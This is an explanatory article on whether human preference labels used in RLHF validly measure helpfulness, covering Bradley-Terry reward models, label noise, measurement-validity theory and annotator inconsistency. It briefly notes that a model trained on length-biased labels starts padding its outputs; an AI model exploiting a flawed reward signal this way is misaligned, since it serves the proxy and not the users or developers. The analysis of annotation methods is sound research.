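# Construct validity of human preference labels and the effect of the answer options offered to annotators

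## What a preference label is and what it is taken to measure

A preference label records a human judgement about an AI system's output, either which of two outputs is better or how good a single output is. The people who give these judgements, often paid contractors, are called annotators. Developers train language models on the labels, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this method on Atari games and simulated robots, where contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting models were called InstructGPT.

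Preference labels are appealing because people can often recognise a good output even when they could not produce one or write down a rule for finding it. But the labels help only to the extent that they measure what the developer wants from the model, and an annotator's choice alone does not establish that they do. Psychologists and education researchers have faced the same problem with tests and surveys for about a century, and the measurement theory they developed to deal with it applies to preference labels with little change.

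### One comparison, from prompt to trained model

Suppose a user asks, "My flight was cancelled. Can I get my money back?" Output A says in three sentences that a passenger who turns down the rebooking can usually claim a refund, and explains how to file the claim. Output B opens with sympathy, suggests ways to pass the time at the airport and recommends calling the airline. An annotator who has been told to choose the more helpful output reads both and clicks "A is better". This adds one row to the dataset, containing the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output. The row doesn't record the annotator's reasons or, in the simplest version of the task, how close the decision was.

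Developers train a reward model on many thousands of such rows. A reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced so that it produces a single number for a prompt and an output. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT. Their annotators ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the reward model replaced the annotators for outputs that none of them had read. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model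 directly on the pairs. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgements are for, points out that almost all questions about the labels also apply to these methods.

### What the reward model learns from a choice

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores, connects choices to rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the common way to model preference data. Write r(A) for the reward of output A to a given prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

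P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, in which the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

If the reward model scores the refund explanation (A) at 1.4 and the sympathetic output (B) at 0.4, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that an annotator chooses A is 0.73. Two annotators drawn at random would then agree about 61% of the time, since they agree when both choose A or both choose B (0.73² + 0.27²). Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair in their data had the same gap, that gap would be about 1.6, but real datasets mix easy pairs with pairs that split annotators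 almost evenly.

Training searches for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With a reward gap of 0 the loss is 0.69, and with a gap of 1 in favour of the chosen output it is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen B instead, the same rewards would give a loss of 1.31. Training on one label alone would increase the gap without limit. Contrary choices on similar pairs limit it, and it settles where the predicted share of choices matches the observed share.

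Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that each output in the usual dataset enters only one comparison. By contrast, 130 models in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. With only one comparison per output, nobody observes the 73% for the refund pair, so the reward model infers it from other pairs with related features.

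The loss depends only on the difference in reward between the outputs being compared. If every comparison is between outputs to the same prompt, adding 10 to all the rewards for one prompt and 50 to all the rewards for another leaves the loss unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues had to set it themselves by shifting the scores so that outputs written by their annotators averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, reports that an existing reward model gave negative scores on average to both the chosen and the rejected outputs in HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, though the chosen ones scored higher. The negative sign alone does not mean that annotators found the outputs bad.

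### How random errors shrink the gaps

Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes choose the lower-reward output, so such a choice is not in itself a mistake. When the rewards differ by 1, they should choose it 27% of the time. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from this model, and 33.6% of them differed from what a noiseless judge would have chosen. The trend under study still appeared, though the paper's hypothesis is that more comparisons are needed for the noise to average out.

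Slips of attention and misclicks come on top of this. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe them with a flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the true choice. If p is the true probability of choosing A, the labels show A with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which always lies nearer to one half. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly learns a gap that is too small:

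| True gap | Learned gap, 10% of labels flipped | Learned gap, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 0.81 |

Flipped labels shrink large gaps the most. When 30% of labels are flipped, no learned gap can exceed 0.85, however strong the true preference is. An output that annotators find far worse than the other then looks only moderately worse, and a true ratio of four to one between two gaps becomes roughly two to one.

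Random labeling errors can shrink the gap between a reward model's scores while leaving the order of the outputs mostly intact, which makes the damage easy to miss. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets. Reward models still picked the better output about as often as before until 30 to 40% of the labels were flipped, but their predicted probabilities drifted toward 0.5. One 7-billion-parameter model did worse, keeping only 79% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF when 30% of the labels were flipped. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly. That seems right when a developer generates several outputs and keeps the top-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, however, the reward is weighed against a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a smaller gap also weakens the labels' influence.

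Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common the errors are. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, which gives a flip rate of 5% because half of random answers are correct. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a loss that removes the bias on average, but their bound on the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 30%, that factor is 2.5. Because the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, offsetting this increase takes about six times as many labels. The true flip rate is unknown in practice, and they propose tuning it by cross-validation.

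None of this helps with errors that consistently favour one kind of output. If tired annotators favour whichever output is on the left, or whichever is longer, the reward model learns to treat position or length as quality, and more labels from the same task only reinforce that error.

### Three assumptions behind the pipeline

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, spell out what the pipeline takes for granted:

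1. The annotator has a preference about the outputs.
2. The annotation task validly captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, aggregation recovers the true signal.

The refund example plausibly meets all three if output B contains a plain factual error, since most people would want the correct information and notice the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons with clear quality differences are like this. If the two outputs were instead "Hello! How can I help?" and "Hi there! What can I do for you?", the annotator might have no preference, but a task that requires a choice would still produce a label. In other cases a preference exists and the task distorts it, for example by hurrying the annotator.

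Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula can be derived by assuming that each output has a single fixed value and that annotators' evaluations vary randomly around it. This derivation treats disagreement between annotators as noise. Suppose instead that 73% of annotators firmly prefer response A because they want information, and 27% firmly prefer response B because they want comfort. The reward model would learn a gap of 1 between the responses, the same as if every annotator mildly preferred A. The labels look the same in both cases, though a developer would presumably want to treat them differently.

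Most research on disagreement concerns this last assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two come first, because a better way of combining answers cannot supply a preference that annotators never had. The logic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how often the assumptions fail, which depends on the content and the design of the task.

### Reliability and validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the example of a person's height to introduce the vocabulary of measurement. Each reading from a ruler equals the true height plus some error. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the person keeps their boots on, the readings may match to the millimetre from day to day, but every one will be too high.

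Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The height readings taken with boots on are reliable, but they are not valid measurements of barefoot height. They would be valid for checking whether the person will fit through a low doorway in those boots.

Helpfulness, like intelligence or socioeconomic status, is a construct, a quality that a measurement is meant to capture but cannot observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a label as a measure of the intended construct. Shepard (2016), writing about educational tests, stresses that the professional standards tie validity to a proposed use, so no test is valid in general. Jacobs and Wallach add that validity is a matter of degree and that several kinds of evidence support it, including whether a measure covers the whole construct and whether it predicts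 other things it should.

The annotation instrument for preference labels consists of the instructions, the question, the answer options (the set of answers an annotator may give), the screen layout and the order of items. Any of these can change the label even when the annotator's preference stays the same.

Suppose that every annotator on the airline project reads "helpful" as "informative". They all agree with one another and make the same choices a month later, so their labels are perfectly reliable. If the developer wanted to know which output a stranded passenger would find more useful, the labels may still be wrong, because some passengers want reassurance first. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise point out that repeating a question will not reveal that an annotator consistently applies a different meaning of the word. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in InstructGPT. Their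 annotators were not the users who had written the prompts, so they had to guess what those users intended. The annotators also put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so labels from one stage cannot simply be substituted for labels from the other.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, calls it "perilous" to test a model on the same annotators who labelled its training data, because success shows that the model has fitted their judgements, not that those judgements capture what the developers care about. Agreement between annotators is easier to measure, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methodology sections gave no figures for it.

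### Where developers still use human labels

By 2026, some stages of training no longer use human labels. When a program can check an output, such as a mathematical result or code that has to pass tests, developers can use verifiable rewards, which are scores set by the check. Checks can also produce preference pairs. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on RLHF, gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean, once with an instruction to use only lower-case letters and once without, and marking the output that follows the instruction as chosen.

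An AI system can take the annotator's place for judgements that no program can check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes this as using an AI proxy in place of the probability that a human prefers one output over another, and warns that bias in the AI judge can distort training. The *Rufus-Air* recipe includes no new human annotation. Its reinforcement learning stage takes prompts from HH-RLHF, ignores their human labels and uses an existing reward model for all scoring.

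Human labels are still used where no output can be checked as correct, as with tone or the quality of a poem. Much safety work also relies on them, including red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and classifiers that screen for harmful content. Researchers who want to personalize models need labels from the individuals concerned. Evaluation has also become a business. According to Lambert, Arena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, reached annualized revenue of about $100 million within roughly eight months of launching a comparison service for enterprises.

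Human labels are also used to check AI judges. The statistical survey describes work that combines abundant but biased AI labels with a small number of careful human ones, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to the AI judges themselves. If a judge agrees closely with the human labels, that is evidence that the two measure the same thing. But if the annotators rewarded sympathy where the developer wanted facts about refunds, an AI judge tuned to match them will also reward sympathy.

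## Defining what the label should measure

The problem with the airline labels began before annotation, because nobody had written down whether "helpful" included reassurance. The annotators therefore supplied their own meaning. Political scientists have the same problem when they score countries on democracy, a word with many competing meanings, and they have developed a way to separate arguments about the meaning from arguments about the score.

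### Four levels from a word to a label

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels in measuring a concept. The background concept is all the meanings people attach to a word. The systematized concept is the specific meaning that a group of researchers adopts, usually with an explicit definition. The third level is the procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt the scheme to AI and call the last two levels measurement instruments and measurements.

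Their running example is text that demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, such as women or people over 40, and then the linguistic patterns that scholars associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. For each pattern, they define an indicator, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output, and they sum the counts to get the measurement. They settle all this before asking who will do the counting and under what guidelines.

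Helpfulness can go through the same levels. The right-hand column is an illustration for the airline assistant, not a published scheme.

| Level | Demeaning text | Helpfulness of an airline assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by demeaning a social group | Everything people mean by a helpful output: correct, complete, clear, brief, kind, safe |
| Systematized concept | Named patterns about named groups, with the counts added up | How well the output enables the passenger to do what they asked about, judged by correctness, coverage and clear next steps |
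| Measurement instrument | Trained annotators, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, a rule for adding | Annotators, guidelines, a question built on the definition, the answer options, the screen |
| Measurements | A total for each output | "A is better" for the refund pair |

Between the first and second rows, the developer drops kindness, a decision about what the assistant is for that a passenger group might object to. Between the second and third, the developer hires annotators who may not know the refund rules. If they don't, their labels will not follow the definition, even if the definition is sound. The labels also depend on a sample of prompts, and leaving out angry or confused passengers limits the conclusions the labels can support.

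Adcock and Collier illustrate the two kinds of objection with a score of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000. A critic may think the score fails to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or may reject the definition itself. Adcock and Collier treat only the first objection as a matter of measurement validity. Wallach and colleagues apply tests of validity to the definition as well, but they also insist on separating the two debates, partly because users and members of affected groups can argue about a written definition much more easily than about an annotation pipeline.

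Machine learning researchers often skip the second level, according to Wallach and colleagues. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, define a stereotype only in general terms, so the crowdworkers who labelled the examples had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalization about a group counts as one. A task that says only "choose the more helpful output" likewise leaves annotators to decide what counts as helpful.

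### Three accounts of validity

Once a definition exists, the developer needs evidence that the labels measure it. Theorists disagree about what would count.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, start from cases where no outside standard can settle what a test measures. They ask the researcher to state a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable things. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlations matter as much as the others,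 because a test of ambition should have correlated with social class and vocational aims.

A network for the refund labels might predict that passengers who read the preferred output ask fewer follow-up questions, that deleting an output's filing instructions makes it lose more comparisons, and that length has little effect on which output is preferred when both contain the same information. If a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow for three explanations. The labels may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have tested it poorly. They also require everyone who uses a measure to accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid will convince the first that it is not. Two developers who disagree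 about whether reassurance is part of helpfulness would likewise disagree about whether the same evidence shows the labels are valid.

Few psychologists carry out this programme. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, as a result, the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) treats validity as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores and the actions based on it. His "scores" include ratings of objects, such as the quality of artistic products, so the account readily extends to outputs. He names two main threats to validity. A measure can leave out part of the construct, as a question about clarity would leave out whether the refund advice is true. It can also pick up things outside the construct, such as the annotator's liking for bullet points.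 People can disagree about what lies outside. Messick notes that skill in communicating is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power". It is similarly unclear whether warmth is part of what a label for a customer-service output should measure.

More controversially, Messick includes the consequences of using the scores in the judgement of validity. Suppose a model trained on the refund labels becomes curt with distressed passengers. If the developer wanted the labels to measure warmth and they missed it, the curtness is evidence against the labels' validity. If the developer deliberately left warmth out of the definition and the labels followed it, Messick would call the curtness a policy problem. Either way, the developer has to look at the trained model before judging the labels' validity.

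Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject much of this as too complicated. For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They want researchers to study how the attribute produces the score instead of looking for validity in correlations with other attributes. For a preference label to be a valid measure of helpfulness, the two outputs must really differ in helpfulness, and that difference must cause the annotator's choice. A developer could test the causal condition by changing only one fact in the refund explanation, or by asking annotators to think aloud. It is harder to show that the attribute exists. If "helpful" combines correctness, coverage and clarity, there may be no single attribute that causes the choice, which is a reason to define something narrower.

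The accounts differ in how they treat labels from annotators who click on whichever output is longer. If the longer output also usually tells the passenger more on this airline's messages, most predictions in a network of the kind Cronbach and Meehl describe would come true, because length and usefulness rise together. To find the problem, the developer would have to think of a prediction that separates the two, such as one about an output padded with empty sentences. A developer who examines consequences, as Messick proposes, might notice the problem later, when the trained model starts to pad. For Borsboom and colleagues, the labels were never valid, whatever they correlated with, because length caused the clicks.

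The causal condition probably matters most for training data, because a correlation in the original data can stop holding once reinforcement learning moves the model toward kinds of output that no annotator compared.

Jacobs and Wallach brought this literature into machine learning without choosing one account. They list seven aspects of construct validity:

- Face validity: the measurements look plausible.
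- Content validity: the measure covers the construct and nothing else.
- Convergent validity: it agrees with established measures of the same construct.
- Discriminant validity: it is no closer to measures of other constructs than theory allows.
- Predictive validity: it predicts related facts that went into neither the definition nor the score.
- Hypothesis validity: it supports what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct.
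- Consequential validity: the effects of using it are acceptable.

Computer scientists usually test whether a model predicts data it did not train on, but a model can pass this test while predicting a poor stand-in for what matters. Some American healthcare models chose patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, largely because their access to care differed, and in one model only 18% of the patients selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this. A reward model that accurately predicts unseen clicks can fail in the same way if clicks are a poor stand-in for helpfulness.

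### Which question the annotator answers

"Which output is better?" can stand for at least four questions.

| Question | What the label records | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which output do you want? | The annotator's own preference | It misreports what the annotator wants |
| Which is better by this rubric? | A judgement under a written standard | It departs from the standard |
| Which would most people prefer? | A forecast about a population | A survey of that population comes out the other way |
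| Which would serve the user? | A judgement about the user's interests | The user would be better off with the other output |

A single annotator could give different answers for the refund pair depending on what she is asked. She might prefer the sympathetic output herself, choose the refund explanation under the rubric, expect six in ten people to prefer the sympathetic output, and still think the explanation would serve the passenger better. If the task doesn't specify which question to answer, annotators will answer different ones, and the dataset will mix their answers. Differences in how groups interpret "helpful" will make the labels more mixed.

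*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that the designer should choose between descriptive and prescriptive annotation in advance. Descriptive annotation asks annotators for their own beliefs and treats the answers as survey data. Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to apply one belief that the designer has written into guidelines. The first two questions in the table correspond to these two paradigms.

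To show the contrast, they had 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but with only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement.

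| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group's question sounded objective, but its annotators agreed no more than the people who reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their annotators disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. A one-line definition of helpfulness in a preference task may well have as little effect, although helpfulness is a different construct and this was one experiment on one dataset. The high agreement in the second group shows only that annotators applied the guidelines consistently, and the guidelines could still define hate speech badly.

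In prescriptive annotation, disagreement is an error to trace to the guidelines or to how someone applied them. In descriptive annotation, it may reflect the differences of opinion that the dataset is meant to capture, or it may be a slip, and the two are hard to tell apart without a correct answer. A descriptive dataset needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item to represent a population. Preference datasets usually have one annotator per pair, as Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. Such a dataset cannot show how opinions on a pair vary, and without detailed guidelines it does not encode one standard either, which leaves it in what Röttger and colleagues call an "undesirable middle ground".

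Datasets of prescriptive labels usually don't show which rule each label was based on. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record the guideline they relied on for each item. For the refund pair, the row would contain "A is better" and the rule on correctness. A developer who later changes that rule would know which labels to collect again.

Padmakumar and colleagues used the third question. They showed three annotators 150 pairs of outputs and asked how ten people would split between the two outputs in each pair. An annotator who prefers A can still answer that only two people in ten would. The average of the three forecasts correlated with an existing reward model's predictions at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer and at 0.57 on prompts with several acceptable ones.

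This wording records how much disagreement annotators expect, which a single click does not. If three annotators answer 8, 7 and 6 out of 10 for A, the average of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry model. But each answer is a forecast, and annotators may know little about the people whose preferences they are forecasting. Padmakumar and colleagues say that forecasts give more reliable results than asking annotators for their own preferences, but they cite no study for this. Their experiment doesn't test the claim, since it uses the forecasts as the standard for judging the reward model. A developer could check a sample of the forecasts by asking a larger group what they prefer.

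The fourth question is the closest to what most developers say they want, but it is also the one annotators are least able to answer. A passenger might enjoy the sympathetic output, rate it highly and then miss the refund deadline, so even the passenger's own choice would not settle which output served them better.

### The case against preference as a target

The refund passenger illustrates a more general objection. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should not treat satisfying human preferences as the goal for AI systems, however accurately they measure those preferences.

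Much of machine learning assumes that a person picks an option c with probability proportional to e^(βU(c)), where U(c) is the option's expected utility and β sets how reliably the person picks the better one. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with utilities as rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people systematically depart from this formula, for instance when the framing of a choice sways them. A single utility scale also requires that people can rank every pair of options. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no fixed way to weigh one against the other, and may work one out only when they have to choose.

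Their other objection is that preferences are the wrong kind of target. People form preferences from reasons and values, but a record of choices leaves out the reasons. Preferences also change over time and between contexts, so it is unclear which ones a system should satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly through interaction with the system. Whether an assistant satisfies expressed preferences therefore does not show whether it respects its users or has shaped what they want.

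Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with normative standards for its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate the standards. They also criticize current practice for confusing judgements under a particular norm with preferences that take everything into account. The answer to "Which output is more accurate?" is a judgement under one norm, and the answer to "Which do you prefer?" is an overall preference, but a dataset can store both in the same column.

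A developer can accept most of this and still use comparisons. Messick stresses that a measure is one indicator of a construct and need not define it. If the construct is a standard for airline assistants, comparing two outputs against that standard gives evidence about which one meets it better, regardless of which one the annotator likes. Padmakumar and colleagues note that comparisons are cheap to collect and have made models noticeably more helpful, so the method will probably stay in use even if it is not the best one.

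The reply works only if someone with the authority to set the standard has written it down. It also leaves open how to weigh honesty against kindness, since a comparison still yields one answer. The designer has to state an order of priority or ask about each quality separately. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves allow reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. Giving refund advice is plausibly such a task, but serving as a general-purpose companion is much less likely to be one.

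### A definition to copy

The definition below answers the rubric question for the airline assistant. It ranks its criteria so that annotators do not have to invent the trade-offs, and it deliberately leaves out sympathy. A definition for a bereavement service would need to include sympathy and say how much it counts. The definition belongs to the second of the four levels, so the guidelines still have to add worked examples and hard cases. The control group in the hate speech experiment suggests that a short definition achieves little without them.

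> The construct is helpfulness to the passenger. Output A is more helpful than output B if a passenger in the situation the prompt describes would be better able to do what they asked about by relying on A alone than on B alone. Compare the outputs first on correctness, which means making no false statement that could cause the passenger to lose money, time or a legal right. If they are about equal, compare coverage, which means answering the passenger's question and mentioning any condition that would change the answer. If they are still about equal, compare how well the passenger can tell what to do next, where to do it and by when. Helpfulness does not include which output you would want for yourself or think most people would choose, sympathy, apology, friendliness, or whether the answer is good news for the passenger. It also excludes safety and compliance with airline policy, which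 have their own questions. Ignore length, formatting and style unless they keep the passenger from finding or understanding the answer. The definition covers messages in English from passengers about cancellations, delays and refunds. The labels are for choosing between outputs that answer such messages. They do not measure passengers' satisfaction or show that the better output is good enough to send.

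## Testing whether annotators have a stable preference

Even with a written definition of helpfulness, annotators may not have a stable preference. An annotator may have no preference between two outputs but pick one anyway, or may choose differently a week later. Survey researchers have worried about such answers since the 1960s, and their main check is to ask the same people the same question again.

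### Why people answer without a settled opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. Party loyalty was far more stable. The least stable answers concerned the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, an issue that Converse thought the typical citizen had "never thought about before and will never think about again" outside an interview. He later used the term "non-attitudes" for such answers, which people give when they hold no opinion on the matter.

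The 13 in 20 figure does not show how many people had no opinion, because at least two explanations fit it. If 30% of people always gave the same answer and the other 70% guessed, 65% would take the same side twice. The result would also be 65% if everyone had a fixed opinion and each answer matched it 77% of the time. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987) describes a reply to Converse similar to the second explanation, in which Achen argued in 1975 that attitudes are stable and vague questions make the answers vary. More interviews would barely help to distinguish the two explanations, since after four interviews 39% of people would have taken the same side every time under the first and 36% under the second.

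Zaller and Feldman studied what people think about when they answer survey questions. They interviewed 457 people by telephone about three policy issues in May 1987, and interviewed 360 of them again in June. Half described their thoughts before answering, and half explained their answers afterwards. Among those who described their thoughts first, about 40% made remarks on both sides of an issue in a single interview, and about two-thirds did over the two interviews. Zaller and Feldman call reasons for taking a side "considerations", and suggest that people hold a mix of them and answer from whatever comes to mind. Their evidence, which they describe as inconclusive, fits the idea that people answer from a single dominant consideration better than the idea that they weigh all of them. Zaller later described answering as sampling from a person's considerations.

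An annotator judging the airline outputs might think first of the money if she has just lost a fare, and of a rude agent on another day. She cares about both, so a changed label would not mean that she had no opinion. Answers in the 1987 study changed less than usual, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to the short gap between answers and to having people discuss the issues. Asking annotators for reasons might make their labels more stable too, although it might also help them remember what they said last time.

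A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering a question, based on what the question makes salient. Ghafouri and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people do not already have a complete ranking of options in mind. In the standard example, people make different medical decisions when an option is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate". The preference may be real at the time, but a label based on it holds for that wording and may not hold for another.

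Other people could form a preference but don't make the effort. When a good answer takes work, they may search their memory only briefly, or not at all, and settle for an answer that seems acceptable. Survey researchers call this satisficing. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, examined the idea with data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans. Typical shortcuts include taking the first reasonable option and rating every item about the same. In a preference task, annotators might choose the left-hand output, or the longer one, after reading a line of each.

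### Sorting the answers into types

Ghafouri and colleagues use this research to define four categories of label, each with its own remedy. The last column shows how they classified 44 repeated ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot outputs on a scale up to 100.

| Category | What lies behind the label | Suggested remedy | PRISM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 (57%) |
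| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot | Improve the task and interpret with caution | 14 (32%) |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 (9%) |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | Use it for training | 1 (2%) |

They propose four tests to tell the categories apart:

- Temporal consistency: does the annotator give the same answer to the same item later?
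- Framing consistency: does the answer survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- Order consistency: does the annotator choose the same output when A and B swap places?
- Cross-item consistency: do the annotator's answers fit together across items about the same value?

For comparisons, the score on each of the first three tests is the share of paired answers that match. On a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues count two ratings as a match if they are within 15 points of each other. They link failures on the first test to non-attitudes, on the second to constructed preferences, and on the third to satisficing or trouble with the task. Failures on the fourth could mean that the annotator has either no position or an unstable one.

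The tests work best together. An annotator who always clicks the left-hand output will pass a repeat test perfectly if the outputs keep their positions, and only swapping them reveals the habit. A framing test needs a repeat test as its baseline, because an annotator whose ratings vary by 30 points on identical wording will also seem sensitive to changes in wording. None of the four tests detects an annotator who consistently uses a different meaning of "helpful", which is a problem of measurement invariance.

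### How often ratings change

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

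Neither percentage measures how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 of those also had identical outputs. In the other 70, the annotator may have liked one output more than the other. The 19.9% is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. An appendix finds 54.9% of pairs inconsistent in a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold. It doesn't explain how the pools differ. The average difference of 23.7 points, reported beside the 19.9%, fits the higher figure better. If four-fifths of pairs differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

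The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts. By the researchers' own analysis, only three of the seven make the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt should get a higher harm rating, as when one asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the direction the researchers expected, so those annotators had noticed a real difference. (The main text defines these categories differently, but the average ratings fit the appendix.)

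The three equivalent pairs give a cleaner result. In 70.8% of 281 observations, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, while 12.5% were 16 to 30 points apart and 16.7% were further apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average ratings of these two prompts differed by 15 points, which suggests that the wording shifted many annotators' ratings in the same direction. Large differences were nearly as common for the other technical pair, about finding weaknesses in software, but its average ratings were almost identical, which looks more like individual instability. PluriHarms did not repeat identical prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7% comes from wording.

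One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and ran an extra survey in which 15 people rated two reworded pairs. Two participants changed a rating by 15 points or more.

### What the 44 repeats can show

In the PRISM classification, limiting the inconsistent pairs to those with the same annotator, prompt, output and model leaves the 44 cases in the table, with scores between 15 and 90 points apart. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that a reader could find balanced or evasive. A third gave 91 and 50 to an output that only repeated the prompt.

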